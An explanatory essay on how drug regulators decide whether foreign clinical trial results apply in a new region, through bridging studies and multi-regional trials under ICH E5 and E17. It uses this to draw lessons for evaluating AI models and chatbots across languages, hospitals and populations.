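# What drug regulators' bridging studies teach about validating AI behaviour across populations

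## When a result from one population is used for another

A bridging study is a limited clinical study that a drug company runs in a new country or region to show that trial results from elsewhere apply there. Regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States adopted the idea in 1998, in the ICH E5 guideline, so that companies would not need to repeat whole trial programmes for each new market. Anyone who tests a product on one group of people and supplies it to another must likewise decide whether the results still apply, and AI developers now face that decision often.

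A drug company that has shown in American trials that its medicine prevents strokes may apply to sell it in Japan. A company that has tested its chatbot in English, and is satisfied that it answers well and refuses dangerous requests, may want to offer it to speakers of Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and Niger. Neither company has evidence about the people it now wants to serve. The drug company has results from a source population, American trial patients, and needs a conclusion about a target population, patients in Japan. The chatbot company has results from English conversations and needs a conclusion about Hausa ones. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the differences between source and target don't change the result, or change it by an amount that can be worked out.

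Chatbot developers mostly don't examine the premise that a result from one population holds for another. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, note that developers do most of their safety training in English and assume that the safeguards also work in other languages.

For a medicine, "population" means people. For an AI system, it can also include hospitals, languages and conversations. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate is used on different patients, and in hospitals with different equipment and record-keeping. A chatbot is used by different people in different languages, and one user may ask for a recipe in the morning and about chest pain at night. What people can afford also matters. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models 100 questions about official statistics,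 in English and four Nigerian languages. On questions about Nigeria in Hausa, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 29% right. N-ATLaS, a much smaller model adapted to Nigerian languages, which the researchers ran on a single graphics card, got 12%. A drug regulator would rightly call these two different products, but tests of the larger model give no assurance to a user who can only run the smaller one.

### What can differ

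Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in patients under 65 and by 4 points in older patients, in every country. In the source country, three quarters of the patients are under 65, so the average fall is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10 points. In the target country, only a quarter are under 65, so the average fall is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 points. The 4-point difference comes entirely from the mix of ages.

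Age in this example is an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes the size of a treatment's effect (or, for an AI system, its failure rate). A difference in mix matters only when it involves an effect modifier. If the target population is also taller, but height doesn't change how the drug works, there is no need to correct for height. Sugai, in *Latest trend of clinical trial requirements (Japan)*, a set of slides from Japan's drug regulator, similarly argues that reviewers comparing regions should look for differences that affect the treatment effect, and that merely finding differences is of little use.

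A change of mix is the easier problem, because anyone who knows the ages in both countries can do the sum above without a new trial. A change in the effect within a kind of case is harder. If older patients in the target country get 1 point instead of 4, reweighting the source data won't reveal it, and somebody has to measure the effect there. Which problem a regulator has depends partly on what the original investigators recorded. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), the E5 guideline, gives as a well-documented example the smaller fall in blood pressure that Black patients get from ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. Investigators whose trials included few Black patients would see this as a changed effect, while those who had included enough could treat it as a change of mix.

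The Nigerian benchmark separates the two kinds of change unusually well, because Afolabi and colleagues asked matching questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Averaged over the eight models, these were the percentages of correct answers in English and Hausa:

| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
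| Hausa | 15.1 | 35.2 | 35.1 |

A developer who had tested only English questions about the United States would expect a score of about 50%, but a Hausa speaker asking about Nigeria gets 15%. How much of that loss we attribute to language depends on which change we make first. If we change the country first, the score falls 30 points for the country and only 5 for the language. If we change the language first, it falls 15 points for the language and 20 for the country. Both splits are correct because the effect of switching to Hausa depends on what the user is asking about. Afolabi and colleagues explain that switching languages lowers the score most on subjects the model knows more about to begin with.

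These are narrow questions, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian items come from one survey report. On a broader English set covering all 54 African countries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Its overall score was 40% because four fifths of the items were statistical. With equal numbers of each kind and the same accuracy on each, it would have scored 73%. How well either figure predicts the model's accuracy in a Lagos school depends on what the pupils ask.

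Measurement can also change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours whom 40 clinicians examined at 19 hospitals. Individual clinicians recorded from about 0 to 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A prediction model that includes this variable therefore uses a different quantity in different clinics. Refusal rates for chatbots have a similar weakness. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a small model refused every harmful request in Hausa, largely because it could barely write Hausa.

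The setting in which a product is used can also affect its results. The E5 guideline divides population differences into intrinsic factors, which relate to the body (such as genes, age and organ function), and extrinsic factors, which relate to the setting. The extrinsic factors include diet, medical practice, language, whether patients take their tablets, and how investigators run trials. If doctors in the target country usually prescribe a second drug alongside the new one, the new one may add less benefit. A prediction model can change the medical practice it depends on. If doctors act on its warnings and prevent some of the deaths it predicted, those predictions turn out to be wrong.

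### How trials and prediction models are measured

Evidence that a medicine works comes mainly from randomised trials. Investigators randomly assign patients to the treatment or to a comparator such as a placebo, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. They compare the groups on an endpoint, the outcome they chose to judge the treatment by, for example death, stroke or blood pressure. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among the participants, but it does not make them similar to people outside the trial.

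When a trial measures the time until an event, such as a stroke, investigators often report a hazard ratio. The *Glossary* from NICE, the body that issues health guidance in England, defines this as the chance of the event over time in the treated group divided by the chance in the control group. At a hazard ratio of 0.8, treated patients have strokes at four fifths of the rate of untreated ones. The ratio can stay the same in a new population even if the drug prevents fewer strokes there. If 100 in 1,000 untreated patients would have a stroke, the drug prevents about 20 of those strokes, but if only 10 in 1,000 would, it prevents about 2.

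A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample. If investigators repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Small studies give wide intervals, so a small local study may not settle the question. Suppose a small local study of the blood-pressure drug finds an average fall of 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 13. This interval includes both zero and the 10-point fall found in the source country, so the investigators still do not know whether the drug works locally as it did abroad, or whether it works there at all. NIHR Evidence's *Glossary*, a British guide to research terms, therefore goes too far in its rule of thumb that an interval including zero means no difference between the groups.

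Diagnostic tests need different measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly identifies, and a false positive is a person without the disease whom the test flags. (Drug regulators use "ethnic sensitivity" in an unrelated sense, to mean how likely a medicine is to behave differently in another population.) Even if a test's accuracy stays the same, the share of its positive results that are false can change in a new clinic, because the disease may be more or less common there. In an ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. Suppose a test catches 90% of malignant tumours and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. About a quarter of its positive results would be false at the cancer centres, and half would be false at the others.

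Many clinical AI systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. Researchers usually summarise how well such a model ranks people by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random person with the disease above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a model for ovarian cancer that reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93). The paper also shows that AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. If all the model's probabilities were divided by 100, a woman who almost certainly has cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%, but the AUROC would still be 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change.

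Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would expose this. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the event. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, lost its calibration in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over the same years. The model was still being used in the same place, but surgery had improved and the patients had changed, which for practical purposes made a new target population.

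External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. When researchers did this for 104 models of cardiovascular risk, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the mix of patients. The accuracy of a model of COVID-19 deaths, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, varied so much that actual deaths in a new location could plausibly be from a quarter of the predicted number to nearly double it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, conclude that researchers can never prove a model to be always valid, and should not expect to. The 2023 paper on validated models recommends a local validation study before a hospital adopts a model. Such a study is close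 to a bridging study but has a narrower purpose. It measures local performance afresh, whereas a bridging study is meant to let a regulator rely on the large body of evidence from elsewhere.

### Repeated trials before 1998, and the two errors

ICH acknowledges in the guideline that, before 1998, regulators often wanted all or much of the foreign clinical data duplicated, partly because they were concerned about ethnic differences. The Japanese case is well documented because it became part of a trade dispute. According to the U.S. and Japan MOSS Negotiating Teams' *Report on Medical Equipment and Pharmaceuticals Market-Oriented, Sector-Selective (MOSS) Discussions* (1986), Japan had historically not accepted foreign clinical data, so foreign firms had to run every required trial on Japanese subjects in Japan, whatever the product's record elsewhere. The American side complained that this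 caused delay and a cost that Japanese competitors did not face, and that Japan required it even where differences among test subjects might not have affected the results. The American negotiators were there to help exporters, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat. But the Japanese side said it was aware of the problem and had already set up a group of scientists to study it.

From 31 July 1985 Japan accepted foreign data on medicines, except for comparative trials, dose-finding tests, and studies of how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. These exceptions covered most of what a regulator needs to know whether a drug works and at what dose, so companies still had to repeat much of their testing. Sugai describes the period before E5 as one of Japanese-only trials and a "large drug lag", in which medicines reached Japan long after they had reached the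 United States and Europe.

The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug industry associations from the three regions negotiated common technical rules, went through 20 drafts of a replacement. Uchida, who sat on the drafting group, recalls in *History of the Discussion on Ethnic Difference at ICH* (2009) that the group discussed the bridging study in drafts 7 and 8, could not reach consensus, and returned to it in drafts 13 to 19. The three regulators endorsed the final text in February 1998. The FDA adopted it that June as *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), which gives non-binding advice on when foreign data are enough and when a local study is needed first.

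Any rule for applying one population's results to another has to balance two errors. A regulator can accept evidence that does not carry over, so that patients take a drug at the wrong dose or a chatbot misleads people in a language its developer never checked. The regulator can also demand evidence that adds nothing, so that patients wait years for a drug that would have worked. People harmed by the first error can usually identify what harmed them, but those harmed by the second mostly never find out, which probably pushes regulators towards asking for too much evidence.

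Whether to repeat trials in a new population depends on the product. Let *p* be the probability that a result fails to carry over, *H* the harm of relying on it when it does fail, and *D* the burden of repeating the trials, including the delay. If a repeat would reliably expose the failure, it is worth demanding only when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. If *H* is ten times *D*, *p* must be above 10%. ICH considers many medicines to have comparable effects across regions, so *p* should be low for them. It is surely much higher for a chatbot going from English to Hausa, judging by the Nigerian benchmark. A bridging study is far less of a burden than a full repeat, so it can be worth running even when *p* is too low to justify a full repeat.

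## How the ICH E5 guideline decides whether foreign trial data can be accepted

The ICH E5 guideline describes when foreign data can satisfy a regulator's data requirements, without changing those requirements. A regulator who follows it must decide whether the trials, wherever they took place, meet its own standards (completeness) and whether results from foreign patients apply to local ones (extrapolation). These are separate questions because a Japanese regulator may learn little about Japanese patients from an excellent trial in Norway, and a drug that works the same way in everyone still needs proper trials.

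A flowchart in Appendix B of the guideline puts four questions in order:

1. Does the data package meet the region's regulatory requirements?
2. Is it appropriate to extrapolate the foreign data to the region's population?
3. Which further clinical studies, if any, does the region need?
4. Is the resulting package acceptable in the region?

The answers to questions 1 and 2 determine the answer to question 3:

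| | Foreign results apply locally | Foreign results may not apply locally |
|---|---|---|
| Package meets local standards | No further study | Bridging study |
| Package falls short of local standards | Extra studies to meet the standards | Both |

A company that needs both a missing trial and a bridging study may be able to run a single trial, if it does so in the new region and designs the trial to serve both purposes.

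### Is the package complete?

To pass question 1, a company must show how the body handles the drug, how the effect changes with the dose, how well the drug works and how safe it is, all in the foreign population. Its trials must use control groups, endpoints and definitions of disease that the new region accepts. If something is missing, the regulator can ask for more studies, such as one in patients with kidney disease or a trial against another drug at its local dose. These studies fill a gap in the evidence, so the company can run them in any region.

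A company fails here if the regulator rejects its endpoint, even when its drug works identically everywhere. FDA's *E5* (2006), a question-and-answer supplement agreed by the ICH parties, confirms that the guideline doesn't apply in that case. AI developers can fail in the same way. If a model can barely write Hausa, a perfect refusal rate in Hausa shouldn't count as evidence of safety in any population.

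The package must also include measurements of how the body handles the drug in people relevant to the new region. The company may collect these abroad, for example from volunteers of Japanese descent in California. These volunteers are genetically similar to patients in Japan, but they eat different food and see different doctors, so studying them can reveal only some of the ways the drug might act differently in Japan.

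### What the body does to a drug, and what the drug does to the body

Pharmacokinetics is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. Investigators usually study it by measuring the drug's concentration in the blood over time. Pharmacodynamics is the drug's effect on the body, such as how far blood pressure falls at a given concentration.

Suppose a 10 mg tablet produces a blood level of 50 units in the source population and 75 in the target population. This difference is pharmacokinetic, and a lower dose may be enough to correct it. If the level is instead 50 in both populations but blood pressure falls half as far in the target population, the difference is pharmacodynamic, and measuring the drug in the blood would not reveal it.

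ICH attributes pharmacokinetic differences mainly to intrinsic factors and considers them easy to identify. Differences in response can come from intrinsic or extrinsic factors, and investigators may be unable to find them without a clinical study in the new region. Some of the extrinsic factors listed in Appendix A have little to do with patients, such as how doctors define and diagnose the disease, and which methods and endpoints investigators use in trials. The same drug can therefore appear to have different effects in two regions even when the patients are similar.

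The guideline is cruder about intrinsic factors. ICH calls for pharmacokinetic comparisons among "the three major racial groups" (Asian, Black and Caucasian), but these labels are sometimes poor proxies for the characteristics that change a drug's effect. *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia* (Skerritt, Chan and Chakravarty, 2026) gives the example of HLA-B\*1502, a gene variant strongly associated with severe skin reactions to the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. Between 10 and 15% of people from southern China and Taiwan carry it, compared with less than 1% in Japan and Korea and at most 0.1% of Caucasians. A trial programme with 1,500 Caucasian patients would include one or two carriers at best. A bridging study in Japan would count as evidence about Asians, but it would be little more likely to reveal the risk to patients in Taiwan.

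*Basic Considerations for Data Pooling Strategy in Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCTs)* describes ethnicity and region as composites of many factors, such as body weight, genes and eating habits. It advises identifying which factors actually change a drug's effect before the main trials begin, if possible.

### Which drugs are sensitive to population differences

Companies cannot test every drug in every population, so ICH asks them to judge early, from a drug's known properties, how likely it is to behave differently in another population. Appendix D lists the properties to look for. It gives reasons for only some of them, but basic pharmacology explains the rest.

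| Property | Less sensitive | More sensitive | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in effect with dose | Flat curve | Steep curve | On a steep curve, a small difference in blood level changes the effect a lot |
| Range of useful doses | Wide | Narrow | A narrow range leaves little room between too little and too much |
| Breakdown in the body | Minimal, or by several pathways | Mostly by one pathway, especially an enzyme with inherited variants | If the only pathway is slow, the drug builds up |
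| Blood level as the dose rises | Proportional | Not proportional | A modest difference in how people clear the drug can cause a large difference in level |
| Share of the dose that reaches the blood | High | Low | Diet can change a low share many times over, but can raise a 90% share by only a ninth |
| Form of the drug | | Inactive until the body converts it | People may differ in the enzyme that converts it |
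| Use with other drugs | Few interactions | Patients often take several other drugs | Prescribing habits differ between countries |
| Misuse | Unlikely | Likely, as with painkillers and tranquillisers | Misuse depends on local habits and supervision |

These properties matter in combination. A drug that depends on one enzyme whose activity varies between people may reach twice the usual blood level in some patients. The excess will do little harm if the drug has a wide therapeutic range and a flat dose-response curve, but it might cause serious harm, such as bleeding, if the range is narrow and the curve is steep. ICH therefore warns that no single property predicts a drug's sensitivity to ethnic factors, and that the choice of bridging study is "ultimately a matter of judgement".

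Large differences seem to be uncommon. Hirano, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development*, reviewed 74 drugs that nine companies launched in Japan between 2009 and 2019. Five (7%) had a pharmacokinetic difference, with average exposure to the drug 1.4 to 1.9 times as high in Japanese or Asian people as in others. The true share could be larger, because the other 69 include drugs with too few data to judge. For four of the five drugs, body weight and known differences in enzymes and transporters could not fully explain the gap. A reviewer working from Appendix D might have suspected a difference for these drugs, but could not have predicted how much the doses should differ.

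Skerritt and colleagues cite a larger review of 620 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2023. Labels reported ethnic differences in pharmacokinetics for 6.5% of the drugs, in safety for 1.6% and in efficacy for 0.6%. Labels can only report differences that somebody looked for, so these figures are probably underestimates too. Still, most differences in blood level evidently don't lead to meaningful differences in safety or efficacy. Antibody drugs, a growing share of new medicines, are even less sensitive to ethnic factors. The body does not break them down with the variable liver enzymes that handle many tablets, and their dose-response curves are often flat.

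### Three levels of demand

ICH describes three levels of local evidence, and the choice between them depends on the drug, the two regions and how familiar the regulator is with both.

A company may not need a bridging study if the drug is insensitive to ethnic factors and the two regions practise medicine and run trials in similar ways. A bridging study may also be unnecessary for a sensitive drug if the populations are ethnically similar and doctors have enough experience with related drugs to know that they behave alike in both regions.

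If the populations differ and the drug is sensitive, but medical practice is similar and the class of drug is familiar, ICH suggests a controlled study with a pharmacological endpoint. Such an endpoint measures the drug's action in the body, such as a fall in blood pressure, and investigators can usually get that measurement faster and from fewer patients than a count of strokes. Experience with related drugs justifies relying on the link between the measurement and the benefit. ICH recommends measuring blood levels at the same time, which helps investigators work out whether a weak response comes from too little drug in the blood or from a weaker reaction to it.

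The most demanding level is a controlled clinical trial, often one that randomly assigns patients to several fixed doses. ICH says a company will usually need one in any of these situations:

- there are doubts about the dose;
- the regulator has little or no experience of accepting trials from the foreign region;
- medical practice or the conduct of trials differs;
- the class of drug is unfamiliar in the new region.

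None of these conditions concerns genes. A drug that is insensitive to ethnic factors can need a full trial because local doctors combine it with other medicines, while a sensitive one may need only a pharmacological study. The trial can be smaller or shorter than the original. For example, investigators may measure cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks, if earlier research has validated it as a substitute. ICH usually considers one successful trial enough.

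The second condition depends on the regulator's experience, not on how the drug works. FDA says a regulator can ask for a bridging study even when the company believes that its drug is insensitive to ethnic factors and that medical practice is the same everywhere. Such a request is consistent with E5 because the need for a study is always a matter of judgement. This makes the procedure hard to predict. Hirano and colleagues collected 22 requests by companies to skip the small safety study in Japanese volunteers that normally comes before Japan joins a global trial. The Japanese regulator accepted 13 and refused nine. In eight of the refusals, the drug had an acceptable safety record abroad and the company expected similar blood levels in Japanese people, but the regulator considered the data insufficient. These accounts came from the companies, so the regulator's reasons may have been better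 than the accounts suggest.

### What a bridging study can find

If the drug's effects, safety and dose response are similar in the new region, the regulator can apply the foreign results directly. ICH sets no numerical threshold for similarity.

The study may instead find similar results at a different dose. The regulator can then often accept the foreign data with an adjusted dose if the company can justify the change, for instance with data on blood levels. Hirano and colleagues list several drugs whose doses differ in Japan. Rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots, reached blood levels 1.4 to 1.5 times as high in Japanese people, and its Japanese dose is 15 mg a day instead of 20. Ticagrelor, which also prevents clots, reached levels 1.4 times as high in Asian people, but its dose in Japan is the same as elsewhere because its effect on the body was similar.

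The Japanese starting dose of eltrombopag, a drug that raises platelet counts, is harder to explain. Japanese people had 1.9 times the exposure, so half the usual dose would have roughly matched the levels elsewhere, but the Japanese starting dose is a quarter, 12.5 mg instead of 50. Japanese volunteers also differed in how their platelet counts rose, which may account for the extra caution. Regulators' preferences can also affect the dose. Skerritt and colleagues cite a review of 62 drugs, mostly for blood pressure and cholesterol, which concluded that Japanese reviewers may give more weight to avoiding side effects and American reviewers to efficacy. A different dose in another country is therefore weak evidence that the patients differ.

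A bridging study can also show that the drug works but include too few patients to show that it is safe, in which case the regulator may ask for more safety data. If the study fails to confirm safety and efficacy, the company needs more clinical data, such as full confirmatory trials, and loses most of the advantage of having foreign evidence.

### Why 300 patients

ICH says that investigators generally need about 300 patients to detect serious side effects that occur in around 1% of them. It doesn't show the calculation. If 1% of patients suffer a side effect, each patient has a 99% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that all 300 avoid it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A study of 300 patients therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one case.

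The same reasoning gives an upper limit when a study finds no cases. Let *r* be the true rate and *n* the number of patients. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this equal to 0.05 to find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

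Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. At 300, both give about 1%.

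Regulators use the rule too. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), an ICH guideline on drugs for long-term use, accepts 100 patients treated for a year. It states that if none of them has a serious side effect, the true rate is probably no higher than 3%. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people are expected to take a new drug before approval. If none of them had a particular side effect, its rate could still be 1 in 500.

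A study large enough to detect a side effect may be far too small to show that it is more common in local patients than in foreign ones. Suppose 1% of patients abroad had liver damage and the true local rate is 2%. Among 300 local patients, investigators would expect six cases instead of three, but about 15% of the time they would find three or fewer and see no cause for concern. If people also develop the condition without the drug, investigators need a control group to tell how many cases the drug caused.

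The same arithmetic applies to conversations with a chatbot. If 300 test conversations in Hausa contain no dangerous answer, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in every million conversations. This limit holds only if the testers drew the conversations at random from the kind real users have, and 300 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence.

### Two invented drugs

Drug A is an American tablet for an overactive bladder that its maker wants to sell in Japan. The kidneys excrete it almost unchanged, doses from 5 to 20 mg work about equally well, and Japanese doctors already use related drugs at American doses. Blood levels are 10% higher in American volunteers of Japanese descent than in other Americans.

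At question 1, the Japanese regulator accepts the trials but notices that the company never studied patients with kidney disease, which matters because the drug leaves the body through the kidneys. At question 2, the regulator finds that the drug is insensitive to ethnic factors and that medical practice is similar, so the foreign results apply. At question 3, the regulator therefore asks for a kidney study, which the company can run in Ohio rather than Japan, and no bridging study. If the kidney study turns out well, the answer to question 4 is yes.

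Drug B prevents blood clots and belongs to a new class. Patients get clots if their blood level of the drug is below 20 units and bleed if it is above 30. A single enzyme, which has inherited variants, breaks the drug down. Japanese doctors would often prescribe Drug B alongside other drugs that American doctors don't use. The American dose of 60 mg gives an average level of 25 units in the American trials, but 37.5 in Japanese volunteers.

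The data package is complete, so drug B passes question 1. It fails question 2 because it is sensitive to ethnic factors, its class is unfamiliar, its dose is in doubt and medical practice differs. The regulator asks for a controlled trial, and the company randomly assigns 450 Japanese patients to 20, 40 or 60 mg. At 40 mg, the average blood level is 25 units, and clots and bleeding are about as common as they were at 60 mg in America. The foreign data therefore apply to Japanese patients at 40 mg.

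However, one patient in the American trials had liver failure. Only 150 Japanese patients took 40 mg, and although none of them had liver failure, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 2%. The regulator asks the company to treat another 150 patients at this dose. If none of them has liver failure, the upper limit falls to 1%, and the company can expect the answer to question 4 to be yes. If the drug had failed to prevent clots at any dose, the company would have needed new confirmatory trials.

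Averages can make a dose adjustment look better than it is. Suppose that three quarters of Japanese patients break drug B down at the American rate, and the remaining quarter so slowly that their levels are three times as high. The average at 60 mg is again 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 37.5 units. Cutting the dose to 40 mg brings the average down to 25, in the middle of the safe range. But most patients now have a level of about 17 units and the rest have 50, so none of them is in the range. A comparison of average blood levels would not reveal this, but the controlled trial probably would, because patients on 40 mg would have more clots and more bleeding than the Americans did. For drugs with important genetic differences, Skerritt and colleagues recommend choosing the dose from the patient's own genes instead of from ethnicity, and this example is a good reason to do so where it is practical.

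### What the questions and answers changed

ICH published ten answers to common questions about the guideline in November 2003 and an eleventh in June 2006. The answers did not change the guideline's text, but settled several points that companies might have interpreted in their own favour.

A drug can work equally well everywhere but be less useful in a new region because the disease is rarer there. A drug that prevents a fifth of strokes may prevent 20 per 1,000 patients in one region and only 2 in another. If it also causes serious bleeding in 5 of every 1,000 patients, those in the second region may be better off without it. The FDA says that regions would probably not repeat a definitive trial in most cases, but that a lower event rate can justify a local trial of the drug's value. A regulator can therefore accept that the drug's effect carries over and still doubt that the drug is worth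 approving.

If a bridging study supports a drug's main use, the regulator decides case by case whether it also supports the drug's other uses, and a quite new use may need another study. The company probably needn't repeat foreign studies of older people, children, or patients with kidney or liver disease if those studies were adequate and the results for the general population carry over.

According to the answers, the regulator will probably want a controlled local trial to show that a sensitive drug works, and can then treat the foreign trials as confirmation. The local trial need not find the same dose or size of effect as the foreign ones. This is a sensible way to use foreign data that the regulator doesn't fully trust, since it spares the company a second local trial.

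China has since built on the procedure with a 2020 rule, which *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* describes. A company can expect to run fewer local studies, or none, if its drug has an acceptable balance of benefits and risks and shows no ethnic sensitivity in Chinese people. If sensitivity is a concern, or if nobody has investigated it, the company must run a bridging study. This gives companies a reason to investigate sensitivity early.

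The June 2006 answer clarified that a company can run a bridging study at the beginning, middle or end of its programme, not only after the foreign trials. A trial that recruits in several regions at once can serve as the bridging study for any region where its results are persuasive.

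## How much local data is enough, and what to do when regions disagree

If a bridging study starts only after the foreign trials have finished, patients in the new region must wait for both. By 2007 Japan's health ministry (MHLW) thought the drug lag had worsened despite bridging. In its *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007), the ministry urged companies to include Japanese patients in global trials from an early stage. In such a multi-regional trial, investigators in several countries recruit patients at the same time and follow one protocol. The company can then apply for approval in all those countries at once. Regulators can also compare regions without wondering whether differences in trial design caused the differences in results.

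But each region now supplies only some of the patients, often a small share. A regulator has to decide how many local patients are enough, and what to conclude if their results differ from those of the other patients.

### One trial in many regions

ICH adopted E17, its guideline for multi-regional trials, in November 2017, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *ICH guideline E17 on general principles for planning and design* (2017). Companies plan these trials assuming that the drug's effect applies in every participating region, and they recruit enough patients to measure the average effect. They then check whether the regions are consistent, which ICH defines as having no clinically relevant differences in effect. E17 sets no numerical threshold for consistency, just as E5 sets none for similarity. If a company expects major differences, it may need to leave a region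 out and study it separately.

Companies may pool regions that are alike in the intrinsic and extrinsic factors that matter for the drug. Canada and the United States are the standard example, because their doctors practise similarly and prescribe similar drugs alongside the new one. Companies may also pool similar patients across borders, such as Hispanic patients in North and South America. Either kind of pooling should be in the protocol from the start, because otherwise a company could choose whichever grouping hides an unfavourable result. Which regions can be pooled depends on the drug. Japan and Taiwan might sensibly be pooled for an antibody, but not for carbamazepine, which can cause skin reactions linked to patients' genes.

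EMA's text of E17 describes five ways to divide patients among regions:

| Allocation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| In proportion to each region's size and disease burden | Small regions may get few patients or none |
| Equal numbers in each region | Recruitment may be very slow |
| Enough to preserve a set fraction of the overall effect | Impractical if many regions want it |
| Enough for a significant result in each region | The trial may become too large to run |
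| A fixed minimum in each region | Arbitrary unless there is a scientific reason for the number |

ICH recommends a balance between the first two, with no region dominating the trial. This is reasonable, but it doesn't give companies a number. Skerritt and colleagues report that uptake of E17 has been slower than regulators and industry hoped, partly because people interpret its advice on pooling and allocation differently. In a survey of drug companies in Japan by the industry associations PhRMA and EFPIA Japan (2022), the question of whether a pooled region was acceptable came up in only eight cases (3%). In five cases, companies were advised to use one of the two methods from Japan's 2007 guidance instead.

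### The share of patients that Japan's criterion implies

Under Method 1 in the 2007 guidance, a company should include enough Japanese patients to have at least an 80% chance that the effect observed in them will exceed half the overall effect. The company may choose a fraction higher than half. A short calculation gives the share of Japanese patients required.

Let *D* be the observed difference between drug and placebo in the whole trial, and *D*ⱼ the difference among Japanese patients. Suppose the true effect, *d*, is the same everywhere. Let *s* be the standard error of *D*, which measures how much *D* would vary by chance if investigators repeated the trial. Companies often plan for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the drug works as expected. At the usual two-sided 5% level, this requires

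*d* = (1.96 + 1.28) × *s* = 3.24*s*

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 1.28 from the power.

If Japanese patients make up a share *f* of the trial, the variance of *D*ⱼ is *s*²/*f*. *D*ⱼ is correlated with the overall estimate because the Japanese patients count towards both. *Regional consistency evaluation and sample size calculation under two MRCTs* (Qing, Ren and colleagues, 2024) shows that the covariance is *s*².

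The criterion is met when *D*ⱼ − 0.5*D* is above zero. This quantity has

- a mean of 0.5 × 3.24*s* = 1.62*s*;
- a variance of *s*²/*f* + 0.25*s*² − *s*² = *s*²(1/*f* − 0.75).

A normally distributed quantity is above zero with 80% probability if its mean is 0.84 standard deviations above zero. The condition is therefore

1/*f* − 0.75 ≤ (0.5 × 3.24 / 0.84)² ≈ 3.72

so *f* must be at least 1/4.47, or about 22%.

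MHLW's figure is about 20%. The difference disappears if we count only trials with a significant overall result, as regulators normally do, since they have no reason to examine consistency when a drug has failed. On average, chance slightly favours the results of successful trials, including those for Japanese patients. Qing and colleagues' formula for this case yields almost exactly 20%.

The required share doesn't depend on the size of the trial, so it would mean about 110 Japanese patients in a trial of 500 and 1,100 in a trial of 5,000. With that share, the Japanese results alone would be significant only about a third of the time. MHLW accepts this because otherwise Japan would need a full trial of its own.

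Meeting the criterion is fairly weak evidence that a drug works in Japan. Suppose a drug has the expected effect elsewhere but none in Japanese patients, who make up 22% of the trial. By the same kind of calculation, the observed Japanese effect would still exceed half the overall effect about a quarter of the time.

The criterion can also give perverse results. A drug passes if its effect is 10 points overall and 5.5 in Japan, but fails if the effects are 14 and 6.5, even though both are larger. Huang, Hung and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials*, attribute this objection to Ikeda and Bretz, who suggested judging the regional result against a fixed threshold instead. Huang and colleagues also show that a region needs a larger share of the patients when a drug must succeed on two endpoints, as Alzheimer's drugs often must.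 In their example, with two weakly correlated endpoints, a region with 30% of the patients has a 78% chance of showing at least half the overall effect on both, compared with 55% for a region with 10% of the patients.

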